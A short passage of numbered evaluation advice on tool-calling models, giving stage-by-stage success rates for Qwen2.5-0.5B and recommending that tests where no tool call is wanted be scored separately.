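4. Separate rates per stage. Out of 100 replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B with random sampling, 54 contained readable JSON, 42 of those named the right tool, 35 also had all the arguments, and 32 had the right values. A developer can see from this that fixing the JSON is the first priority but wouldn't be enough.
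5. Tests where no call is wanted. Report these separately, and count a malformed call as an attempted call. Shahriar and Mastoi's prompts all require a call, so a model that called a tool in reply to "hello" would lose nothing.
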